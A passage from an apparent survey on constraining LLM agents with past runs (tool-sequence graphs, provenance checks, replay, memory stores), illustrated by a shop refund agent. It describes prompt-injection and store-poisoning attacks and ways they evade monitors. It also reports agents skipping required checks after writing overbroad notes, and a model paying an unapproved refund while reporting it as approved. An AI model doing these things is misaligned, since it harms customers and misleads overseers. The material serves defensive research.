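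A change of purpose is harder to detect. The manager may have approved the payment because the kettle was cracked, and the agent may later propose paying the same amount to the same card as an apology for a late parcel. The two calls can have identical arguments, so the software can distinguish them only if the approval includes the reason. Approvals can also go out of date, and ConLeash doesn't yet support time limits such as "allow for today".

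Anthropic examined actions that its classifier had failed to block. In most of them, the classifier had detected the danger but treated an earlier approval or a vague request as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of a stable preference. At the rates in Anthropic's experiment, a habitual approval is also weak evidence that a request is safe. Suppose one request in 100 is dangerous, and people approve every safe request and 86.4% of the dangerous ones. Among the approved requests, 0.87% are still dangerous, compared with 1% before anyone looked. With the 95% approval rate seen after 50 requests, the figure is 0.95%. Software that learns from past decisions should therefore give little weight to quick approvals,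 and more to decisions where the person refused, changed the call or wrote down a reason.

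## Allowing only actions that match earlier legitimate runs

The shop's software also logs every refund run, including which tools the agent called, in what order and with which arguments. If staff confirm that a set of these runs was legitimate, software can let the agent repeat what it did in them and block or further examine anything else. Nobody has to write rules for each tool, and the software enforces this limit even when the model doesn't follow it, unlike an example placed in the context as advice.

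*MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared written lessons with enforced ones in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments. The agent broke the rules in 70% of episodes, whether or not its prompt included lessons from earlier failures. When software turned the same evidence into checks that blocked the forbidden step, the share fell to zero.

Researchers were learning access rules from computer logs before language-model agents existed. According to *VEPA* (2026), a central concern in that work was that rules learned from few records would permit too much.

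### Which tool may follow which

*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph from the tool calls an agent makes while working through legitimate tasks during a staging period. The graph has an arrow from tool *a* to tool *b* only if *b* directly followed *a* in at least one of those runs. After staging, AgentGuardian interrupts the agent if it takes a step that has no arrow in the graph.

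Three refund runs are enough to build a small graph:

| Run | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Cracked kettle, paid | ticket → order → rule → refund → reply |
| Late return, refused | ticket → order → past cases → rule → reply |
| Photo needed | ticket → order → reply |

Together they allow these steps:

| After this call | The agent may call |
|---|---|
| Ticket | Order |
| Order | Rule, past cases, reply |
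| Past cases | Rule |
| Rule | Refund, reply |
| Refund | Reply |

If an attacker injects an instruction to pay at once into a ticket, the agent may call the refund tool immediately after reading the ticket. No earlier run did that, so the graph rejects the call.

The graph also blocks some legitimate tasks. If a customer has cracked kettles in two orders, the agent needs to look up the second order after refunding the first, but no earlier run went from a refund to an order lookup. The shop could add such a run, but the new arrow would close a loop from order to rule to refund and back. The agent could then repeat the loop any number of times, refunding another of the customer's orders each time. The $200 limit wouldn't stop it, because it applies to each order separately.

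Checking one arrow at a time also lets through sequences that never occurred as a whole. The agent could consult past cases, read the rule and then pay, even though the only run that consulted past cases ended in a refusal. AgentGuardian partly prevents this by also storing the sequences that led up to each tool.

An agent can follow the same steps as the kettle run and still pay an attacker's account, so AgentGuardian also learns limits on each tool's inputs. It groups similar inputs from the staging runs, and a language model writes a text pattern for each group. It also records the usual hours of use, the length of the text and the processing time.

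One published policy allows a research agent to read files only between 07:33 and 20:25. Abaev and colleagues describe its path pattern as limiting the agent to text files in two folders, but the printed pattern has a third option that matches almost any path ending in ".txt". An operator would have to read the generated patterns closely to notice such a gap.

The tests covered a research assistant and an IT support agent, with 60 staging runs each. AgentGuardian caught 18 of 20 tasks that broke the policy and wrongly rejected 8 of 80 legitimate ones. Unusually long inputs or processing times caused half of these rejections, and workflows missing from the staging runs caused the rest. In 6 more of the 80 tasks, AgentGuardian stopped the agent after the model had made a mistake, such as inventing a file name.

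The test included only twenty violations, and some were easy to spot. One published example is an email address without an @ sign, which an ordinary web form would reject.

More staging runs made the input patterns stricter. With 10 runs, the pattern for writing files accepted any text, and with 60 it was much narrower. The graph, by contrast, can only become more permissive, because a new run can add arrows but never remove one.

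### Where each argument came from

A pattern learned from customers' account numbers will also match an attacker's account number. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the sources of the arguments. The system separates tools that act from tools that retrieve data, and marks a retrieval tool as untrusted if outsiders can write what it returns. For the refund agent, the order lookup is trusted but the ticket lookup is not.

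With each call, the agent has to report where every argument came from and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. The software draws an arrow from each source to the call, which produces a provenance graph of the run. Two refund calls can follow the same sequence of tools and still have different graphs:

| Argument | Source in a legitimate run | Source in an attacked run |
|---|---|---|
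| Order number | Ticket | Ticket |
| Amount | Order | Ticket |
| Account to pay | Order | Ticket |

A classifier then estimates the probability that the call is malicious. It uses 17 features, such as the share of arguments that came from untrusted tools and the number of untrusted tools a value passed through. The system allows the call if the probability is below 0.33 and blocks it if it is 0.66 or higher. For calls in between, the system first looks up recipients, account numbers and similar values in a list built from legitimate runs, and allows the call if the values are known and come from trusted sources. A language model judges the remaining calls by comparing them with the user's request.

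Where a value came from matters because the same value can be right in one task and wrong in another. In one simulated office, some users want the agent to email lily.white@gmail.com. In another task, the user only wants to delete a calendar event, but an attacker has injected an instruction to send Lily the attacker's text. A fixed list of allowed recipients would let the attack through if it included her and block legitimate emails if it didn't. Agent-Sentry traces her address in the second task to an untrusted tool, and the judge blocks the email because the user never asked for one.

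Agent-Sentry's classifier learns from labelled attacks as well as permitted behaviour. Another version replaces the classifier with rules that combine 11 handwritten detectors. If no rule applies to a call, this version allows it rather than denying it by default.

Both versions rely on the agent to report where its information came from, but an injection may have misled the agent. The software checks part of this report, for example by searching untrusted text for a value that the agent says came from the user. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that such checks only reduce the problem.

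### Coverage of new tasks

Sequeira and colleagues tested Agent-Sentry by replaying stored runs of seven simulated agents. Their own collection has 3,299 legitimate runs and 2,081 successful attacks. They also used a set of runs on the original AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks, with 126 legitimate runs and 544 attacks.

| Learned from | Tested on | Version | Attacks blocked | Legitimate runs blocked |
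|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Large set | Other tasks in the large set | Classifier | 96.8% | 3.6% |
| Large set | Other tasks in the large set | Rules | 95.3% | 10.7% |
| Large set | Original tasks | Classifier | 90.9% | 35.6% |
| Large set | Original tasks | Rules | 95.0% | 20.9% |
| Original tasks | Held-out original runs | Classifier | 91.2% | 30.9% |
| Original tasks | Held-out original runs | Rules | 93.2% | 12.9% |
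| Original tasks | The same runs | Rules | 94.3% | 4.9% |

Poor coverage mostly harms legitimate work. In the invented workload of 10,000 tasks with 100 attempted attacks, the classifier would block about 356 legitimate tasks if they resembled its training runs, and about 3,524 if it blocked them at the rate for the original tasks. Successful attacks would rise from about three to about nine.

The original tasks often leave every detail to an outside file, so the sources of a legitimate payment look like those of an attack. Users in the large set more often supplied at least one detail themselves. The number of legitimate runs also matters. The shopping agent had 11 among the original tasks, and the classifier trained on that set allowed 36.4% of them, even with part of the large set added to its training data.

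The last row of the table gives the headline result, which the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) repeats. That row measures how well the rules describe the runs they were built from, so the held-out rows are a better guide for an operator whose agent will receive new requests. Agent-Sentry is the only paper the survey lists for comparing an agent's actions with a baseline of past runs, so there is little other evidence to check these figures against.

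On the large set, the language-model judge did nearly as well without the learned checks, allowing 98.0% of legitimate runs and blocking 95.4% of attacks. With a less carefully tuned prompt, those figures fell to 82.0% and 75.5%. The learned checks make the system less dependent on that prompt. They also make it faster, with the full system adding about 0.07 seconds per run, compared with 2.4 seconds when the judge examined every action.

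### Attacks that resemble normal work

If an operator matches new tasks to past runs more broadly, the agent can accept more of them, but attackers also have more behaviour to imitate. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a clinic's agent that chooses a department based on a patient's symptoms. If the agent sends someone with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, it has still called its usual tools in the usual order.

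TraceAegis therefore also learns rules about meaning from past runs, such as which symptoms belong with which department. It flags suspicious runs for investigation. The benchmark used to test it has 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal behaviours each for healthcare and corporate purchasing. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed anomalies and false alarms, was 0.93 for healthcare and 0.96 for purchasing.

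*AgentSentry* (2026), which describes a different system from Agent-Sentry, reports that most of the prompt injection attacks TraceAegis missed were written as guidance on how to do the task. Such attacks could leave the agent's tools, arguments and order of steps valid. TraceAegis also interfered with legitimate work, probably because an unusual but harmless step looks much like a malicious one.

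Agent-Sentry's judge has a similar weakness. It checks whether values come from passages that give the agent instructions, so it may accept a forged invoice that lists the attacker's account number in the usual place. The attacks in Agent-Sentry's tests varied in wording, but none were adapted to the provenance checks.

Narrow matching can greatly reduce how often an agent completes its task. Zhao and colleagues tested OntoGuard, which checks actions against a model of the task built from demonstrations. In simulated household tasks, an ordinary agent succeeded 85.1% of the time and the agent with OntoGuard 29.9%. But the agent with OntoGuard did better on two of the other three benchmarks, and in a crafting game it succeeded 78.3% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the ordinary agent. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of narrow matching, but it suggests that an operator can't assume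 a drop in success on one kind of task will hold for another.

### Replaying a recorded procedure

In a stricter design, the agent repeats a recorded procedure instead of planning a new one. *Get Experience from Practice* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, called AgentRR, for record and replay. It records successful runs by a person or a model and summarises them as "experiences" at two levels. A low-level experience contains the exact clicks or tool calls, with blanks for details that change. A high-level experience contains only the plan, and a model works out the steps for the new situation.

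Check functions determine how far a replay may depart from the recording. Each is either code or a written description that a small model applies, and people should audit it before relying on it. Check functions can enforce the order of steps, the preconditions for a step, limits on its inputs and the number of times a loop may run. For a refund, they could require an order lookup first, limit the amount to the item's price, require the original card and allow only one payment. The limit on repetition would prevent the endless loop that the graph permits.

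The paper's only case study is an online form. A user recorded two ways of filling it in, and the check function later blocked filling in "date" after "gate" because that order appeared in neither recording. This prevents an error if the order of the two fields matters, but it is a false denial if they are independent. Two recordings aren't enough to tell which is true.

When a low-level experience doesn't fit the new task, AgentRR uses the high-level one instead. This gives the model more freedom just when the situation differs from the recording, so the safety of the replay depends more on the check functions. Feng and colleagues report no success rates or tests against attacks, so AgentRR is mostly a proposal with a prototype. They consider the conflict between generalisation and safety fundamental and limit the prototype mainly to repetitive tasks such as forms, hotel bookings and online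 purchases.

### Reusing a conclusion

Keerthana and Gupta (2026), in *CORTEX*, require an exact match and reuse only the conclusion of an earlier case, not its actions. CORTEX stores each conclusion with the rules and sources behind it, and with the answer (yes, no or unknown) to every condition the rules tested. It may reuse the conclusion only if all of the following hold:

- The record is still active, and its verifier is still trusted.
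- The same sources apply, and digital fingerprints show that neither the sources nor the rules have changed.
- The versions of the relevant tools match.
- The date of the new decision falls within the period the record covers.
- The task and its output are of the same type as before.
- Every condition has the same answer as before, and any other detail that affects the output is the same.

The reused conclusion must then pass the current checks on its sources and output.

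In a worked example, a rule gives people access to a service from age 50, and a new version lowers the age to 45. CORTEX concludes that a person aged 47 gains access. It can reuse this conclusion for someone aged 48, because both people fail the old condition and meet the new one. When a third version raises the age to 49, the fingerprint changes and the recorded conclusion no longer applies. A search for similar cases would still find it, and the person aged 48 might wrongly get access as a result.

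A valid conclusion isn't enough to authorise an action. If the refund agent found yesterday that cracked kettles qualify for a refund, it could reuse that finding for Dana today. Before paying her, it would still need to check the order's current state and its own authority to pay, and guard against paying twice. Otherwise it could miss the store credit that an employee gave her overnight.

Keerthana and Gupta prove that an exact match gives the same conclusion as working it out afresh. The proof assumes that people have correctly translated the rules into code and that CORTEX registers every change to its sources. If the code misstates a rule, both methods give the same wrong answer.

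Reuse also takes work, because the software has to search for a record in every case:

expected saving = *p* × (cost of fresh reasoning − cost of replay) − cost of lookup

Here *p* is the share of cases with a reusable record, and the times for reasoning and replay are averages over those cases. Reuse saves time only if the first term exceeds the lookup time. In an invented example where fresh reasoning takes 10 milliseconds, replay takes 4 and lookup takes 3, reuse saves time only if more than half of all cases have a match.

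The main test used 500 synthetic people in each of two areas, medical recommendations and insurance coverage. In each area, 250 cases filled the store and the other 250 tested it. CORTEX reused a conclusion in 93.6% of the medical cases and 100% of the coverage cases, which cut the number of rule evaluations by 63% and 70%. But the median time rose slightly, from 31.93 to 32.07 milliseconds for medical cases and from 7.62 to 7.76 for coverage cases, so lookup and checking used up all the time saved. Organizations should expect lower match rates than these, because all 1,000 test cases were variations on eight families of rules.

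Looser matching gave worse results on the same cases. With all its checks, CORTEX gave the test's reference answer in every case. Without the check on expiry dates, it did so in 409 of 500 medical cases and 399 of 500 coverage cases. When it mixed material from different versions of the rules, the figures fell to 279 and 259.

For cases that nearly match, Keerthana and Gupta propose adapting the old conclusion and checking every step the change affects, but they haven't tested this. When they gave CORTEX families of rules it had no records for, it reused only its general procedure and worked out each conclusion from scratch. All 1,000 answers matched the reference, but the procedure took more work than an ordinary evaluation.

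### Bad runs in the store

A boundary built from past runs permits whatever those runs contain, including attacks nobody noticed. Suppose a forged ticket once got the refund agent to pay an attacker's account, and the run entered the store as legitimate. The store then has an example of a refund to an account named in a ticket, so the boundary may treat the same pattern as normal when the next forged ticket arrives.

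AgentGuardian's method assumes that nothing misleading happens during staging. Abaev and colleagues suggest leaving out rare inputs or having IT staff review them. A frequency threshold would also leave out honest exceptions, such as the late return during the courier strike, and it would let through an attack that had succeeded several times. Sequeira and colleagues could label their runs reliably because they had planted the attacks themselves, but a shop has to find out which of its runs went wrong. With its handwritten detectors, Agent-Sentry blocks a call outright for a combination of warning signs only if that combination never appeared in a legitimate run. One attack mislabelled as legitimate could therefore disable that block and leave the decision to the later checks.

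Recorded runs can be bad even without an attacker. When Abaev and colleagues used smaller models, planning errors entered the recorded runs and made the learned policies worse. Bad runs could also come from a shared store like the one Feng and colleagues envisage, where users download experiences recorded by strangers, with ratings and audit marks. A high rating may show that a procedure completes its task, but users may not notice if it also sends their data elsewhere.

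Collecting more good runs doesn't necessarily remove a permission learned from a bad one. In TraceAegis, new runs can add relations between tools but can't invalidate existing relations, so the operator would have to delete the bad run and learn the relations again.

Systems that learn what to block can also block legitimate work. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026), one bad episode cut an agent's success on legitimate tasks from 50 of 50 to 18 of 50, while attacks stayed blocked. Zhao and colleagues found a similar problem without an attacker. Before using a rule learned only from failed runs, they replayed it over old logs and found that it would have interfered with 61.4% of successful runs.

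Before adding a run to its store of earlier runs, the shop could use software to do a similar replay and list every new step, input or source the run would permit. Another ordinary kettle refund would add nothing to the list, but the first refund to an account taken from a ticket would add a new source. An employee could then review that run before the agent was allowed to act on it as a precedent.

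## How prior examples carry errors into new tasks

An agent can also read an earlier case as advice before it decides what to do. The case makes some actions more likely but, unlike AgentRR's check functions or CORTEX's exact matching, doesn't block any. Advice is more flexible than a boundary because the agent can adapt an old case to a new task, but the agent can also copy the old case's mistakes.

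### What a past run contributes

In *Beyond Retrieval*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much past runs help agents on 2,391 simulated tasks involving websites, office software and apps. They stored 623 successful runs. Each new task followed the same procedure as a stored run, but usually with different details, such as another person, file or date. Software picked one stored run per task, and the agent either received it in one of three forms or worked without it.

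| What the agent received | Tasks completed | Tokens per task |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 38.4% | 15,200 |
| A general summary of the run | 47.9% | 8,100 |
| The whole run | 51.6% | 18,400 |
| A note adapted to the new request | 62.3% | 9,400 |

The adapted note did best and used 48.9% fewer tokens than the whole run. A model writes it after reading the old run and the new request. The note gives the procedure, when it applies, which details to look up again, and what to verify before finishing. For a cracked kettle, the refund agent might follow the note's procedure to fetch the order, read the damaged-goods rule and refund the original card, but it would take the order number, amount and card from the new case.

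Looking up the details again matters most when the old and new cases differ a lot. In the tasks with the largest changes, agents that read the whole run reused an outdated detail 46.9% of the time, compared with 10.9% for agents with the note. A refund agent that made this mistake might pay the previous customer.

A shop would probably see smaller gains than these. The researchers built each task from a stored run, so the stored runs nearly always included a useful one. They also didn't measure whether reusing a run led agents to break a policy.

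### Similar cases, similar outputs

Agents tend to copy closely matching cases, whether or not those cases are right. Xiong, Lin and colleagues call this experience-following in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025). They studied three agents: one that answered questions about hospital records, one that predicted a car's path and one that identified network attacks. For each new task, the agent received the most similar past tasks and its outputs for them. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the new output resembled the stored output.

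If the stored output is wrong, the agent is likely to repeat the error, and if it then stores its new output, two records will contain the error. Xiong and colleagues compared four rules for adding runs to the store. The table shows each agent's accuracy or success rate.

| What enters the store | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
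| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that match the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The first two agents performed worse when they stored every run than if they had learned nothing. All three performed best under the strictest storage rule, but that rule is a proxy for careful human review, and a shop rarely has a known right answer to check each refund against.

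To isolate the effect of the errors, Xiong and colleagues gave the driving agent the same retrieved tasks but replaced its own outputs with correct ones, and it immediately did better. Under the two looser rules, the original agent fell further behind this error-free version as it completed more tasks, which suggests that the errors were spreading. Under the strictest rule, the original agent caught up and was slightly ahead after about 2,000 tasks.

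When a model decides a refund request, the decisions recorded in past cases can influence it more than the facts of those cases. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), models decided requests under written policies after reading three past cases. One customer had played a game for three hours and wanted a refund after an update removed the co-operative mode that the shop advertised. The policy guaranteed refunds only for less than two hours of play. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request in none of six tries when the three past cases ended in a denial, and in all six when the same cases ended in an approval.

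Across 65 close calls, switching the recorded decisions in this way raised the approval rate by 41.7 percentage points. The facts of the prior cases had the opposite effect. When the cases included no decision, the model's approval rate was 26.2 points lower after it read cases that deserved approval than after it read cases that deserved denial. This may be because the new request looked weak beside the strong cases.

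Yao and colleagues chose requests on which the model's decisions had been inconsistent, so the effect would be smaller in clear cases. Past decisions also had more effect when their cases resembled the request. In a separate run, the effect was 43 points when the past cases were near-copies of the request and 9 points when they were near-copies of a different request. A wrong decision in the shop's records therefore does the most harm to the requests that match it most closely, which are also the requests for which the search will retrieve it.

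### Lessons that outlast their deletion

Some agents store general lessons as well as records of earlier runs. In *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (Fang, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026), a model extracted tips from earlier runs, such as confirming that a payment method exists before checkout. The tips raised one measure of success by up to 14.3 percentage points on new tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps.

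But a lesson can leave out the condition that made it true. The refund agent might conclude that the shop accepts late returns after seeing that a manager accepted one during the courier strike. It then accepts another late return, and the software stores that run too. If an employee later deletes the lesson, the agent can draw it again from the second run, when there was no strike.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this loop error reproduction. Their remedy is to keep the runs but discard each lesson after the task the agent wrote it for. In household tasks, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded its lessons and 26.7% when it stored them. Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 96.0% and 92.7% of the time, respectively. Discarding lessons also helped both models in a shopping test.

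These results show that stored lessons can hurt performance, but not that the same errors recur. To investigate recurrence, Wang and colleagues traced which lessons the agent had retrieved during the runs that later produced new lessons. They called a lesson suspect if agents succeeded less often when they retrieved it. In most of six settings, lessons with a suspect ancestor were more likely to be suspect themselves. The researchers describe this link as an association, since difficult tasks could explain the low success rates of both the lesson and its ancestor.

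Even harmless sessions can produce lessons that are too broad. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) had users tell agents to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. The agents then wrote notes for future sessions. Of 599 notes, 93.0% were broader than the user's instruction.

In later sessions, the agents faced simulated high-stakes tasks, such as changing where a payment goes. Without a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 almost never acted without the necessary check. With their own notes, Sonnet acted without it in 66–81% of cases and Opus in 35–58%, depending on the kind of task. Replacing the notes with the original conversation usually lowered these rates, but they still ranged from 10% to 60%. So even when a narrow permission is worded accurately, an agent can apply it too broadly.

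### One correct decision before a wrong one

In all of these cases, something in the store was wrong, too broad or out of place. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* that a correct decision can also lead to a violation, even within a single session. They tested 13 open-weight models from nine developers, all small enough to run on one graphics card.

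Each model worked through a queue of ten requests to delete files, approve refunds or remove software packages. The seventh item was always restricted, for example a refund above the agent's limit without a manager's approval. In one version of the queue, the third item was a look-alike, which carried the same kind of restriction, but someone with authority had lifted it. In the other version, the third item was ordinary. Nothing else differed, so the effect of the precedent is

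effect = P(releases item 7 | look-alike at 3) − P(releases item 7 | ordinary item at 3)

where releasing an item means carrying out the request. A model that judged each item by its own record would score zero. The table shows how often some of the models avoided releasing the restricted item.

| Model | Safe after ordinary item | Safe after look-alike |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 94.5% | 47.1% |
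| Nemotron-Cascade-2 | 74.5% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.0% | 69.8% |
| Granite-4.2-8B | 94.8% | 85.9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 100.0% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100.0% | 98.9% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 100.0% | 99.7% |

All 13 models did worse after the look-alike, but for Seed-OSS the difference was only 4 releases in 1,536 runs. The published table also uses the sampling setting that produced the largest effect for each model. The main test ran with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off, but reasoning didn't remove the effect. In a simulated phone company, Nemotron-3.5 with reasoning on broke a rule against lifting certain line suspensions in 237 of 384 runs after correctly lifting a similar one, compared with 18 of 384 after a different kind of permitted change.

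In one refund queue with a $200 limit, a manager had approved a refund of $2,150 but not a later one of $2,400. Qwen3.5-9B paid both, and its closing summary listed both as having manager approval. When the third item was an ordinary refund instead of the $2,150 one, the same model stopped at the $2,400 refund and asked the user about the missing approval. The error was more likely when the approved and unapproved amounts were similar. Qwen3.5-4B never paid the $2,400 refund without an earlier approved exception, but it paid it in 13.5% of runs after an approved refund of $210 and in 56.2% after one of $2,150.

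To find out why, Tian and colleagues took runs in which a model had released the look-alike, changed only that action to "skip" or "ask the user", and had the model decide the seventh item again. In most models, the later decision moved in the same direction as the edit. Changing a release to a skip at an ordinary item had only about a fifth of the effect, so the models were carrying over their treatment of the item that looked most like the current one, not simply repeating their earlier actions.

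The researchers then wrote each item's status beside it, so the model no longer had to work out whether the restriction still applied. This removed at least 87% of the effect in every model tested, while restating the rule generally removed less of it. The models could evidently follow the rule once they had the status, but after a precedent they failed to work out the status from the record. When the researchers had models write a one-word verdict before each action, most of those that wrongly released the item had first marked it as allowed.

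### When the next refund looks the same

Suppose Dana has received $150 in store credit on order 5512, and a manager approves a further $64 refund, bringing the total to $214. A few tickets later, Ravi reports a cracked kettle in order 5513. He has also received $150 in store credit, but nobody has approved going over the limit for his order. If the limit exists only in the prompt, the agent may refund Ravi because it has just refunded Dana.

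Stating the status would help, but software that has the status on record can also block the payment. The shop's gate would hold Ravi's refund for the manager, since Dana's single-use approval doesn't cover it.

The gate can't do this when the status depends on judgment. Suppose Dana's photo shows a crack, Ravi's shows a scratch, and the shop gives refunds only for cracks. If Ravi hasn't received store credit for his order, his $64 refund passes every rule the gate can test. The shop then depends on the model to judge Ravi's photo separately from Dana's.

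Tian and colleagues trained eleven models to reproduce the decisions of another model, Qwen3.8-27B, which was rarely misled. The training changed only a small add-on to the models' weights. Qwen3.8-27B made its decisions on queues that contained both a look-alike and a restricted item. Each queue had a twin in which the restriction had been lifted, so the right answer depended on the item's record rather than its kind. On new items of the same kinds, the eleven models' safe rates after a look-alike rose to at least 99.9%, and they still released the items they were allowed to release.

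The training examples had to include the look-alikes. Without them, Granite's safe rate fell to 42.1%, about half its rate with no training. In two of the eleven models, the improvement did not fully carry over to new kinds of task. A shop that rents a model through an online service may be unable to train it this way. It could instead have the same model judge each refund again in a fresh context, without the earlier tickets. That removed the effect in six of seven models but did not help Granite, and it requires an extra model call for every release.

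A model that refuses a request may grant it on another try. When the researchers sent the same restricted request to Nemotron-3.5 in ten separate sessions, it released the item at least once in about 75% of cases with the look-alike and 18% without. Software that automatically retries refused refunds would therefore undo much of the protection.

### What may enter the store, and who may write it

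Xiong and colleagues' results support storing only checked runs, provided the check is reliable. A shop could wait until the complaint period has passed before storing a case, or have an employee review a sample and store only those cases. Either way, examples accumulate more slowly, so the agent has fewer close matches to learn from.

Using a language model as the reviewer costs less. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 vet each new lesson in the shopping test, success rose from 38.7% to 46.0% for an agent that relied on stored lessons. But adding the vetted lessons to the agent that normally discarded its lessons lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%, so a lesson that passes review can still be unhelpful in a particular task.

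Yao and colleagues propose a different check, in which a model decides each retrieved case again from its facts before the agent sees it. This could catch a decision that an employee recorded wrongly. It might also overturn a sound exception, because the facts on file may not include the manager's reason for granting it.

Write access matters too, because an agent that follows similar cases may follow one that an attacker has planted. Scanning for malicious text isn't enough, since in the experiments of Liang and colleagues the agent wrote the notes itself after ordinary conversations. The shop could allow the agent to log what it did, but let only the policy team mark a case as a precedent or write a general lesson.

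This restriction need not make the agent less useful. Averaged over three benchmarks and three models, agents that kept only their runs completed 53.5% of tasks, compared with 49.0% for those that kept only lessons. Agents that wrote lessons and then discarded them completed 59.9%. The restriction doesn't keep customers' words out of the logs, so reviewers still have to check the tickets for false claims.

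### Conditions that no longer hold

A run that was correct when stored can later mislead the agent. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, tested this on 134 simulated household tasks. The stored runs had all succeeded, but some of their commands used an older format. Qwen2.5-14B completed 72.4% of the tasks without the stored runs and 20.1% with them. Correcting the outdated commands, which appeared in 19 of 877 lines, raised its success rate to 82.1%.

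The same could happen to the shop after a software update. If the refund tool used to take amounts in cents and now takes dollars, an agent that copies the old call for a $64 refund will request $6,400. The total limit would hold that payment, but a $1 refund would become $100 and go through.

Each record should therefore include the conditions under which it was right, as CORTEX's records do, and the reason for any exception. In an example from Liang and colleagues, acting without a check is right in one situation and harmful in all others. An agent that follows a note exactly does no harm if the note specifies that situation. If the note omits it, the agent acts without a check in every situation, and the share of harmful actions equals the share of later situations that differ from the first.

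Real agents don't follow notes exactly, and how broadly a note said it applied didn't reliably predict how often an agent acted unsafely. Where possible, software should therefore check a case's recorded conditions before the agent reads it. If the record of the late return names the courier strike and its dates, the software can leave the case out once the strike has ended.

### When a remembered fact needs checking

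Some remembered facts can change at any time, and checking all of them before every action would be slow. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* that whether an agent checks a memory should depend on the planned action as well as on the memory. An agent might use a two-month-old address to send routine documents, but should confirm it before sending something valuable.

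An invented example shows the calculation. Suppose Dana's remembered address has a 5% chance of being out of date. A check costs $1 and is right 95% of the time, and declining to send the parcel costs $10 in delay. If *D* is the damage from sending it to the wrong place, the expected costs are:

send without checking = 0.05 × *D*  
check, and send only if the address passes = 1 + 0.05 × 0.05 × *D* + 0.095 × 10  
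decline = 10

In the second line, 0.05 × 0.05 is the chance that the address is wrong and the check misses it, and 0.095 is the chance that the check rejects the address, rightly or wrongly.

| Damage if the address is wrong | Send | Check first | Decline |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $10 | $0.50 | $1.98 | $10.00 |
| $400 | $20.00 | $2.95 | $10.00 |
| $5,000 | $250.00 | $14.45 | $10.00 |

The memory is the same in each row, but the cheapest choice changes from sending to checking to declining. At $5,000, sending is too risky even if the address passes the check, so paying for the check would be a waste.

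The system built on this idea, AMV-Guard, identifies the remembered facts behind a proposed action, estimates how likely each is to be wrong, and runs a check only if the result could change the decision. In tests with deliberately altered facts, an agent that never checked carried out harmful actions in 66.7% of cases. An agent using AMV-Guard carried out no harmful actions and still carried out every action that was safe as first proposed. A version that used the same estimates but didn't adapt its checks as results came in was equally safe, but its checks used 50% more resources.

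A simplified version of AMV-Guard did less well in AppWorld. It reduced harmful actions from 19.0% to 7.9% of cases, but task success also fell, from 35.5% to 28.0%. That trade is reasonable for payments, but not for drafts that a person will read anyway. AMV-Guard also needs an estimate of the damage each action could do, and if the shop sets it too low, the agent will skip checks it should make.

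### Deleting old records

Checking each action before it runs leaves bad records in the store. Xiong and colleagues tried deleting records that agents rarely retrieved, and records that had led to poor results. The second method raised the network agent's accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7% when results were judged against known answers. But it lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model judged the results, apparently because the model sometimes removed useful records.

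Combining the two methods with known answers cut the hospital agent's store from 1,012 records to 248 and raised the agent's accuracy from 38.9% to 42.9%. For refunds, however, deleting rarely used records would again lose honest exceptions, so the shop would do better to delete records by cause. For example, when the policy team changes the damaged-goods rule, it could delete every case that staff decided under the old version.

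Deleting a mistaken lesson also requires finding the runs it influenced. Fang and colleagues argue that each lesson should keep a link to the run it came from. The software also needs the reverse link, from each run to the lessons the agent read during it. With both links, an employee who deletes "the shop accepts late returns" can find the returns the agent accepted because of it and withdraw them as precedents.
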